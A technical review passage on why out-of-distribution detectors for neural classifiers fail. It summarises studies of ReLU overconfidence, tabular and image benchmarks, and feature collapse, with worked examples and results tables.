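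The averaged confidence of several networks need not approach 100% as an input moves away. Suppose that five networks each become fully certain about a corrupted record. If all five predict "survives", the averaged confidence is 100%, and the variance and mutual information are zero. If one predicts "dies", the averaged confidence is 80%, which would be low enough to flag the record in a hospital where the model is usually 95% sure. With a three-to-two split, it is 60%. These scores depend only on how the predictions split, so once the networks have settled, moving the input ten times further away doesn't change them.

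An ensemble therefore detects a distant input only if its members extrapolate differently. Networks trained on the same records will often agree on whether a high value is a bad sign, and then they extrapolate in the same direction. Dropout passes share most of their weights, so they are even less likely to disagree. The anchored ensemble's better results fit this explanation, because its training procedure keeps its members diverse. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem rules out an uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, at least for these measures and a fixed number of ReLU networks. It does not prove that every ensemble must fail, because they leave open how the final level of uncertainty depends on the members' diversity. They also leave open whether the results extend to GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU now common in large networks, or to categorical features, which cannot grow.

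### Later tests on tables

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the scaling experiment with newer versions of the data and 24 detectors, and reported exact figures. They trained a plain ReLU network and two networks adapted to tabular data, a ResNet and FT-Transformer. The table gives the AUROC on eICU for scaling factors of 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Detector | Plain ReLU network | ResNet | FT-Transformer |
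|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.41 → 0.27 → 0.14 | 0.49 → 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.51 → 0.56 → 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.40 → 0.27 → 0.14 | 0.49 → 0.35 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.56 → 0.70 |
| kNN | 0.60 → 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.75 → 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.69 → 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.80 → 0.88 |

As the theory predicts, confidence and energy get worse at detection with distance on the two ReLU networks, while both feature distances get better. Energy does no better than MSP, which suggests that the largest slope is usually positive. Temperature scaling did not change MSP's AUROC on the ResNet, which stayed at 0.17 for the largest factor.

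Even the best detectors reach only about 0.9, probably because multiplication barely changes values near zero and leaves zero itself unchanged, so some "corrupted" records are hardly corrupted. Density-based methods that work directly on the records do better at small factors. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, reached 0.84 at a factor of 10, where no detector in the table was above 0.74.

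A detector called ReAct allows a more direct test of the mechanism. It caps each feature before the final layer, which keeps the logits from growing indefinitely. On the ResNet at a factor of 1,000, ReAct had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.19 for the ordinary energy score. Capped features can still produce high logits, however, and on the plain network the cap raised the AUROC only from 0.14 to 0.31.

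FT-Transformer avoids the reversal. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which relates the features of a record to one another. A simpler explanation is that FT-Transformer rescales its activations to a standard size just before the final layer. This bounds the logits, so the proof no longer applies. In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence still rose in some directions away from the data and fell in others.

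The reversal also appeared with uncorrupted records. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and used the eICU patients as OOD data. MSP had an AUROC of 0.13 on the plain network and 0.20 on the ResNet, while the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.99 and nearly 1. When they swapped the datasets, MSP's AUROC was 0.51 and 0.64. They suggest that eICU's training data is more varied because it comes from many hospitals, and that this reduces overconfidence. It is unclear whether the eICU patients lie far enough from the training data for the theorem to explain the reversal, because the experiment did not scale up their values.

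In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) repeated the eICU scaling test with a new detector, which compares a trained network with an untrained copy. It scored 0.65, 0.83 and 0.90 at the three scaling factors, slightly higher than the Mahalanobis detector. They used only FT-Transformer, and their figures for the older detectors match those from 2023, so the study adds no new evidence about ReLU networks.

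Some newer models for tables do not extrapolate in this way. TabPFN, for example, receives a set of labelled rows and the row to classify, and predicts without further training. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of such predictions and found that far from the labelled rows, confidence returns to the prior (the overall class frequencies). This is safer than certainty, but the confidence can still be high. In the 2023 version of eICU, 6.8% of patients died, so a model that fell back on the prior would be 93% confident that any patient would survive.

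Wu and colleagues tested unknown classes and new sources of data, such as new users, but not scaled features. On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.76 for an unknown class and 0.51 for known classes from new sources. When all the test rows came from new sources, confidence had an AUROC of 0.18, while feature distance had 0.87. The ranking reversed without runaway confidence, because confidence fell further on the rows the model should have accepted than on those it should have flagged.

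## Why do image and text classifiers often lose confidence on unfamiliar input?

The corrupted hospital records were unfamiliar because each contained one enormous value. Photographs and sentences become unfamiliar in other ways, and classifiers usually become less confident when they do. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant answer, which is close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

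### The best constant guess

Suppose a model had to give the same prediction f for every input. Its best choice would be the one with the lowest average loss L on the N training labels y_i, where the loss is the penalty for error that training tries to minimise:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

Kang and colleagues tested three losses, each with a different f*. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% for each, the lowest confidence possible. If one class dominates, as survival does in the intensive-care data, f* gives that class a high probability. For mean squared error, f* is the average label. For Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which suits models that predict a number and its uncertainty, f* is the mean and standard deviation of the labels. If the training labels were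 the ages 20, 30, 40 and 70, f* would be a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 19.

The choice of loss can also make the constant guess a cautious action. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, where naming the right class earned +1, naming a wrong one earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as they added noise to pictures of cars. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data.

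### Evidence from eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews. They then tested each network on less familiar data:

- CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions
- sketches and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes
- household objects in clip art, artworks and everyday photos instead of product photos
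- unseen subclasses of the training classes, in two datasets
- skin lesions of patients from other countries
- blurred faces, for a network that estimates age
- reviews by other Amazon users

The experiments measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that test examples came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Across losses, architectures and types of data, predictions were generally closer to the constant guess when the score was higher.

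This score measures how easily one can tell two datasets apart, which isn't quite the same as how far apart they are. Kang and colleagues point out that a subset of the training data that shares one distinctive feature would score high, even though the network would probably handle it well. The score also cannot exceed 1, so it cannot distinguish far data from even farther data. Most of the test images, such as the sketches, still belong to the training classes, so benchmarks that define OOD by class would not count them as OOD.

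The evidence on text is weaker. Reviews by other users are only mildly unfamiliar, and Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant guess. The result is also weak evidence of how classifiers behave on text in another language or random strings of words, which would be much further from the training data.

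### How the signal fades

A layer's offsets, or biases, are the same for every input, so information about the input reaches the next layer only through Wφ, the product of the layer's weights W and the previous layer's activations φ.

Suppose a layer has weights (2, 0), so it responds only to the first of two activations. A familiar input with activations (3, 1) produces 6, while an unfamiliar input with activations (1, 3) produces 2, although both vectors have the same length. If three successive layers each weaken the unfamiliar signal by a factor of three relative to the familiar one, it ends up 27 times weaker, and the biases largely determine the output.

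Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, less of the activations lay along the directions the weights amplify most, and Wφ shrank, especially in the later layers. They also calculated the network's output with a late layer's activations set to zero, leaving only the biases, and it closely matched the constant guess. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

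Their theory explains this only in part. For a simplified two-class network with labels +1 and −1, they prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. This gives the constant guess if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set. They also prove that in very deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights respond almost entirely to one direction, so the output is small if the activations at any layer have little component in that layer's direction. They expect this to happen with unfamiliar inputs, because training never adjusts the weights for them, but they do not prove it.

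### The length and direction of the features

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, analysed how the final layer turns weaker features into lower confidence. Leaving out the offset, the logit of class c is

ℓ_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_c

where w_c is the class's row of the final weight matrix and θ_c is the angle between that row and the features z. In trained networks, Pearce and colleagues found that these rows have similar lengths and point about as far away from one another as possible. Suppose there are K classes, every row has length 1, and the features point towards one class at an angle θ and equally away from all the others. The confidence is then approximately

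p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ [cos θ + 1/(K − 1)]))

The table gives some values for ten classes.

| Feature length ‖z‖ | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.5 | over 99.99% |

A shorter feature vector and a less typical direction each reduce confidence, and together they reduce it much more. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on three MNIST digits. Six example digits had feature lengths of 8.1 to 10.0 and confidences of almost 100%. Four pictures of clothing had feature lengths of 1.3 to 3.9 and confidences of 56% to 99%. But when they trained the network on clothing instead, one digit had a feature length of 5.8, within that network's range for clothing, and a confidence of 100%.

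The arrangement of the class rows also affects detection. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the rows in three worse arrangements and trained the rest of the network on the digits, accuracy stayed above 99%, but AUROC for detecting clothing dropped from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.74.

They also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax scores on ordinary benchmarks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image datasets and tested each against the other four. A score based on the entropy of the softmax output had an average AUROC of 0.884, while a density model fitted to the same features reached 0.926. They attribute this difference of 0.042 mainly to high confidence in regions of feature space without training data. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1, to unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with those of familiar ones. A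 better density model would reduce the share attributed to overlap. The split also varied between datasets, and for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, overlap accounted for only 0.015 and high confidence away from training data for 0.097.

### Missing familiar features, or noticing new ones?

These results fit the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that such detectors work mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent and hardly respond to new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of features the network never learned to represent.

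For example, a photograph of a dog beside an unknown machine still contains all the features that raise the dog logit, so a detector may miss the machine. A dog half hidden behind a fence shows fewer of these features, so the detector may flag it even though it is familiar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) show a real case of the first kind in *In or Out?*. A transformer accepted a picture of a flying fox, an animal missing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because it confidently recognised the oranges in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't count this as an error, because "orange" is an ImageNet class, even though the confidence was unrelated to the animal.

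Classifiers often stay confident, however, when a new class resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". On NINCO, the hand-checked set of objects from outside ImageNet, MSP on a pretrained transformer accepted every image of the Galápagos fur seal, which networks often confuse with the sea lion. It accepted 81% of the doughnuts, which resemble bagels, but only 22% of the sky pictures.

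The hypothesis may also help explain why the endoscopy network assigned polyps to its no-instrument class, since missing features can count as evidence for a class like that.

### Why this is compatible with the theorem on rays

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that move ever further along a straight line, whereas fading occurs when the pattern of the input changes. Both effects can occur in the same network. Kang and colleagues prove their theorem on fading for simplified networks with no biases in their hidden layers, so multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α. A large enough α therefore turns even a small lead for one class into near-certainty. Kang and colleagues exclude this by limiting the length of the input to 1. In the last row of the table above, making the features 100 times longer likewise restores near-certainty without changing their direction.

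Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled up, and a strange photograph is rarely a scaled-up version of a training photograph. Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes the usual two-dimensional plots of overconfident classifiers misleading. In two dimensions, scaling up a training point is the most obvious way to create an outlier, and there are no complex patterns for a network to extract or miss. Text is limited too, because it consists of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up.

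Normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, affect growth and fading differently. Once the network is in use, batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training, so it only multiplies by and adds constants. A ReLU network therefore stays piecewise linear, and the theorem still applies. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations separately, which stops them from growing without limit. It does not stop fading, because activations of equal length can still differ in how well they match the next layer's weights, as (3, 1) and (1, 3) did in the example. Kang and colleagues found similar fading in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

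However, bounded inputs and activations don't guarantee low confidence. If the feature vector has norm 10 and the difference between two classes' weight vectors has norm 2, the gap between their logits can reach 20, which makes the classifier almost certain of one class over the other.

### Images made to produce high confidence

A deliberate search can find strange images that a classifier labels with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in some class. For a network trained on MNIST, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds, although the images looked nothing like digits.

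When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it produced images like television static, which AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. Even so, confidence in the static reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after only 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a typical piece of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing some copies of a repeated piece often lowered the confidence slightly. The network was apparently responding to familiar parts even though the whole image was unrecognisable.

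Random sampling seldom finds such images. Pearce and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 9-by-9 black-and-white images and gave a network about 100 million random patterns of that size. The patterns it classified most confidently all had digit-like features. However, there are 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, possible patterns, so the sample covers a minute fraction and doesn't show how many others would fool the network.

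Kang and colleagues found that deliberately altered digits also break the pattern they observed, producing larger activations than ordinary digits and predictions further from the constant guess. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image, had the same effect on the network that estimates age from faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

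### Noise that nobody optimised

Confidence often stays high on noise even without a search. Hein and colleagues created noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Training data | Its own test images | Other image datasets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 |
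| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 |

Confidence is always lower on unfamiliar images than on the network's own test images, but it remains far above an even guess (0.10 with ten classes, 0.01 with a hundred). The CIFAR-10 network is also more confident on noise than on any of the other image datasets, including photographs of real objects. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to raise confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network's mean confidence rose to 1.00 and the AUROC fell to 0.035.

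Limiting pixel values to the valid range doesn't prevent this high confidence either. Hein and colleagues made the noise images from their scaling test valid again by lowering every value above the maximum to the maximum. Confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the training data. At CIFAR-10's median scaling factor of 8.1, about two-thirds of the pixels in such an image become pure white.

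### Simple tests that detectors fail

Bitterwolf and colleagues propose 17 "unit tests" made of simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey ones. A broken or covered camera could produce images like these. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them at the usual 95% threshold.

MSP does well here, as we would expect if confidence depends on familiar features. It accepted no black, white or grey images on a pretrained transformer or on two versions of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Bitterwolf and colleagues give detailed results for seven tests on these networks, and MSP failed only one. In that test, it accepted 60.5% of the images on the ConvNeXt trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 13.5% on the version pretrained on a larger collection.

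The Mahalanobis detector and ViM both accepted every black, white and grey image on both versions of ConvNeXt. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. Each of these two detectors failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. ViM can still be better than MSP on natural images. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, it accepted an average of 41.5% of the images in each NINCO class, compared with 47.2% for MSP.

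## Why do detectors that measure feature distance miss distant inputs?

The Mahalanobis detector accepted plain black images on both ConvNeXt networks, although a black image looks nothing like a photograph of an animal or a vehicle. Detectors of this kind compare features. Two very different inputs can have almost the same features because a classifier only has to keep the information that separates its classes and may discard the rest.

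### A weight that shrinks to zero

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first gives the class, 1 or −1. The second describes the setting, and it is 0 in all the training data. The network computes one feature:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Since x₂ is always 0 in training, w₂ doesn't affect the classification loss. But weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂², shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The classification loss pushes w₁ back up but not w₂, so w₂ approaches zero.

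If training ends with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) are 100 apart, but both have the feature z = 3. Every score computed from z is the same for both, so no threshold can accept one and flag the other. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues give a more general version in which the setting may vary during training, as long as it is unrelated to the class. The best linear features still ignore the setting, because responding to it increases the penalty without helping to predict the label.

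In practice, training may stop before the weight reaches zero. Whether a detector can detect the weak signal that remains depends on how it scales each direction. Suppose the network has two features, 3x₁ and 0.001x₂, and the setting x₂ has a standard deviation of 1 in training. The input (1, 100) then has the features (3, 0.1). The kNN detector will miss a shift of 0.1 if neighbouring training examples are typically 0.2 apart. The Mahalanobis detector divides the squared shift by the variance. Since 0.1 is 100 standard deviations in this direction, it adds 10,000 to the squared distance.

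### The information-theoretic argument

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues argue that training on a single domain removes information about the domain from the features. They measure this with mutual information, I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing b reveals about a. It is zero when the two are independent. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- An image x consists of two independent parts, the class features x_y, which determine the label y, and the domain features x_d, which determine the domain.
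- All training images come from one domain.
- The network's features z depend only on the image and keep all its information about the label.
- Among all such features, training finds those that minimise I(x; z) − βI(z; y), where β is a constant.

The last expression is the information-bottleneck objective, which penalises information about the image and rewards information about the label. The theorem's conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0.

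In the proof, all features that satisfy the third assumption carry the same information about the label, so those that score best on the objective carry the least information overall. With six equally common tissue types, the label takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Features that also recorded one independent bit about the domain would need 3.58 bits, so they can't be optimal.

This describes an idealised learner. Ordinary training minimises the classification loss, which does not directly penalise I(x; z). Features at the theoretical minimum would encode only the label, so every slide of one tissue type would have identical features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

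A second gap in the theorem is that a feature can carry no information about a setting over the training data but still respond to it outside that range. Suppose the setting x₂ stays between −1 and 1 during training, and the feature is x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10). The max term is zero throughout training, but at x₂ = 100 it raises the feature by 90, which a distance-based detector would easily detect. Ruling out such responses requires something like weight decay in addition to the theorem.

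For partial losses, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a quantity from limited information about it. If half the test images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, telling them apart takes 1 bit. A detector with error rate e must then satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the number of bits the features carry about which half an image belongs to. With 0.5 bits, the error rate is at least 11%. With 0.1 bits, it is at least 32%.

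A poor detector doesn't show that the features lack information, because the inequality can only show that they contain it. Yang and colleagues concede this and say their experiments do not measure I(x_d; z) directly.

### The geometric argument

*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes the same loss through the shape of the training features. Their total variance is the variance between class means plus the variance within classes. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Late in training, the features of each class often draw close to a single point, which leaves nearly all the variance in those C − 1 dimensions. For the six-class tissue network, that is 5 of 2,048 dimensions.

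The paper measures this concentration with the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

Here q_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction of the features. If five directions share the variance equally, r is 5. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, r is 1.38. The tissue network's effective rank was 5.2.

Yang and colleagues then assume that ID and OOD features both lie close to this class subspace, at a typical distance of at most t. They also assume that the two groups nearly match within the subspace, with an average difference of at most ε. Moving a feature vector by some distance changes its distance to its k-th neighbour by at most the same amount. The kNN scores of the two groups can therefore differ by at most

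ε + 2t

on average. (The difference here is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one must shift one group's scores to reproduce the other's.)

The energy score depends even less on what lies outside the class subspace. The rows of the final weight matrix W lie almost entirely within that subspace, so W multiplies anything outside it by a small factor η. If η is 0.01, the logits retain only a hundredth of any signal that remains outside the subspace. The limit becomes ‖W‖ε + 2ηt, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A similar limit holds for MSP.

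The Mahalanobis detector could amplify that signal, but many implementations add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the shift of 0.1 adds only about 1 to the squared distance, instead of the 10,000 in the earlier example. Logit scores, kNN and this version of Mahalanobis lose sensitivity together because they start from the same flattened features.

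Yang and colleagues call these bounds diagnostic and do not claim they are tight. A small difference between scores doesn't imply poor detection. Suppose all ID features sit on the training features of their class and all OOD features lie 0.1 away. The kNN scores differ by only 0.1, but a threshold between them separates the groups perfectly. The example also contradicts the published form of the kNN bound, which has 4t² in place of 2t. With t = 0.1 and ε = 0, that bound would be 0.04, which is less than the actual difference of 0.1. The squared term is correct for squared distances, but the kNN score uses unsquared distances.

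The assumption about OOD features is also only approximately true. In 38 of 40 training runs, images from other domains had more of their feature vector outside the class subspace than ordinary test images did, so a sufficiently sensitive detector could still find some signal.

### How often the detectors fail

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on eight single-domain datasets. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as unseen classes from the same domain. For images from other domains, they used eight collections, including digits, textures, outdoor scenes and chest X-rays.

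To catch 95% of the images from other domains, the Mahalanobis detector also flagged 25.55% of ordinary images, while kNN flagged 34.98% and the energy score 52.69%. To catch 95% of the images from unseen classes in the same domain, they flagged 70.12%, 70.28% and 73.92% of ordinary images, respectively. (The results for the eight datasets average to 22.5% for Mahalanobis on other domains, not the 25.55% in the paper's summary. The other summary figures differ from these averages by less than 2 points.) Distant data is therefore still easier to detect on average, but a detector that rejects a quarter of legitimate inputs to catch most of the distant ones is of little use in a hospital.

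Some individual results reverse the average pattern. For the tissue network, the energy score had to flag 61% of ordinary slides to catch 95% of the images of unseen tissue types, and 71% to catch 95% of the images from other domains. The table gives more results for this network from *Domain Feature Collapse*. Each figure is the percentage of ordinary slides that a detector must flag to catch 95% of the OOD images.

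| Detector | Unseen tissue types | Chest X-rays | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.1 | 3.3 | 38.2 | 46.8 | 96.1 |
| Energy | 61.0 | 3.1 | 41.1 | 89.1 | 98.5 |
| kNN | 40.0 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 8.7 | 13.2 |

MSP easily detects chest X-rays, the only other medical images, but is nearly useless on textures. The distance-based detectors do much better than MSP on textures and somewhat worse on X-rays. Of the eight foreign collections, they do worst on the digits.

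The ResNet-50 results in the two papers agree almost exactly on several datasets, so the papers probably used the same trained networks and are not independent evidence.

DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a large and varied collection, provides stronger evidence that training causes the loss. To catch images from other domains, the Mahalanobis detector had to wrongly flag 1.09% of ordinary images when it used the original DINOv2's features, and 22.30% after DINOv2 was fine-tuned on the single-domain datasets. Both papers use the original DINOv2 to restore the missing information.

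### Does the effective rank predict the failures?

If the geometric explanation were complete, detectors would fail most on the datasets with the most concentrated features. The table ranks the eight datasets by how often the Mahalanobis detector flags ordinary images when it catches 95% of images from other domains.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Effective rank | Mahalanobis (%) | Energy (%) |
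|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 79.2 |
| Clothing | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 70.7 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 50.1 |
| Waste | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 14.5 | 35.0 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 46.5 | 70.6 |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 52.2 | 62.9 |

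In six datasets the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which the paper calls severe collapse. The kidney network collapsed severely but has the best Mahalanobis result, while the rock network did not collapse severely and has the second worst. Effective rank describes how the training features spread out, but it doesn't show where the features of a foreign image will be.

The kidney network also shows that a collapsed network may keep information about the domain. At its threshold, the Mahalanobis detector misses 5% of foreign images and flags 3.7% of ordinary ones, so it misclassifies 4.3% of images in an equal mix of the two. By Fano's inequality, the features must contain at least 0.74 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two groups apart. The energy score does badly on the same network because the logits omit most of this information.

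Yang and colleagues attribute the high rank of the rock and waste networks to the variety of images within each class. Less training may also explain it. The rock, waste and yoga-pose datasets are by far the smallest and have the largest share of variance within classes. Every network made 300 passes through its data, so those trained on small datasets took far fewer steps and had less opportunity to lose the varied features they had learned from ImageNet.

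### Overlapping features and irrelevant ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to networks trained on varied data. Feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors test whether the network's label prediction is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that a classifier has no reason to learn the difference.

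Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. Fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from a truck, so the network didn't have to learn the features that separate cats from dogs. The detector could also miss a more distant object if it shared the few features the network relies on, although this experiment tests only a near one.

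To estimate how much error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. Ordinary detectors can't do this because the OOD data isn't known beforehand. Li and colleagues count the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects from classes outside ImageNet, this gap was more than 5 percentage points even with the largest version of DINOv2.

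The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If the OOD features formed a small cluster in the middle of a ring of ID features, no flat boundary would separate them well, but a detector based on distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error estimates the overlap but doesn't limit how well a non-linear detector can perform.

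The second problem is that irrelevant feature directions may obscure the ones that distinguish OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the 32 to 256 principal directions that worked best for each OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. For iNaturalist and textures, much of the error came from irrelevant directions.

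Suppose an OOD image is unusual in only one direction, by 5 standard deviations. This adds 25 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If the features follow a normal distribution, each other direction adds a random amount with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Over 2,048 directions, the sum has a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64, so an extra 25 hardly stands out. It would stand out clearly over 32 directions, where the standard deviation is only 8.

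Choosing the right directions requires knowing which kinds of inputs to detect. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and iNaturalist. Dividing by the variance can also hurt detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, detection improved at every step. In the single-domain networks, however, Mahalanobis did better on average than kNN, which doesn't divide by the variance. Whether rescaling helps or hurts depends on whether the low-variance directions contain the remaining signal or mostly noise.

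The logits depend only on the features, so where the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the logits can't separate them either. Logit-based scores can also fail because a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks are less confident about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores was around 0.6. Striped textures are far from the training data, but such scores did about as well as guessing at separating them even from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

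A classifier trained only on ID data often learns features that separate distant data, as the ImageNet benchmarks show, because telling 1,000 varied classes apart requires many kinds of features. Li and colleagues conclude that detection with such a classifier is misconceived from the start, but their experiments support only the weaker conclusion that it offers no guarantee.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) presents its findings as complementary to this argument. It reports that one benchmark had placed a trained class in the OOD set, and that correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A reversed ranking can therefore come from a mislabelled test, which is easy to fix. The paper still supports the main diagnosis, because it finds a similar gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle on a different set of tests.

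### Short feature vectors

The Mahalanobis detector also accepts black images on networks trained on ImageNet. The explanations above don't cover this case, because ImageNet is not a single domain. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the failure to the length of the feature vector. Images with little variation in colour produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, and on many networks the detector rates short vectors as typical.

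The detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which is appropriate if every class has the same spread. Vectors from a high-dimensional normal distribution should vary little in length. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of feature vectors in a SwinV2 transformer trained on ImageNet varied much more than this, both between and within classes.

Suppose one class has features around (2, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and another has features around (0, 20) with a standard deviation of 5. The shared variance is the average of 0.25 and 25, about 12.6. A black image with features (0.1, 0.1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.29 from the first class, while the average for training data is 2. The detector therefore rates the black image as more typical than most images in the second class. If it had used the first class's own variance, the squared distance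 would have been about 14.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distance. In the example, the black image's features become (0.71, 0.71), and the two classes lie around (1, 0) and (0, 1) with similar spreads. The image's squared distance rises to about 18, while the average for training data stays at 2.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, normalisation reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The drop was larger for the SwinV2 network on NINCO, from 58.2% to 31.3%. On the 17 unit tests with simple artificial images, the original detector failed 5, 10 and 14 on three networks, and the normalised detector failed none.

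Artificially lengthening the features of OOD images also made the images easier to detect, and shortening the features made detection harder, which supports the explanation. Normalisation did not help on three of the 44 networks. Two of these were transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as little as the detector assumes.

A short feature vector tends to lower softmax confidence, which is probably why MSP handled the black images well, but it can make the Mahalanobis detector score an input as typical.

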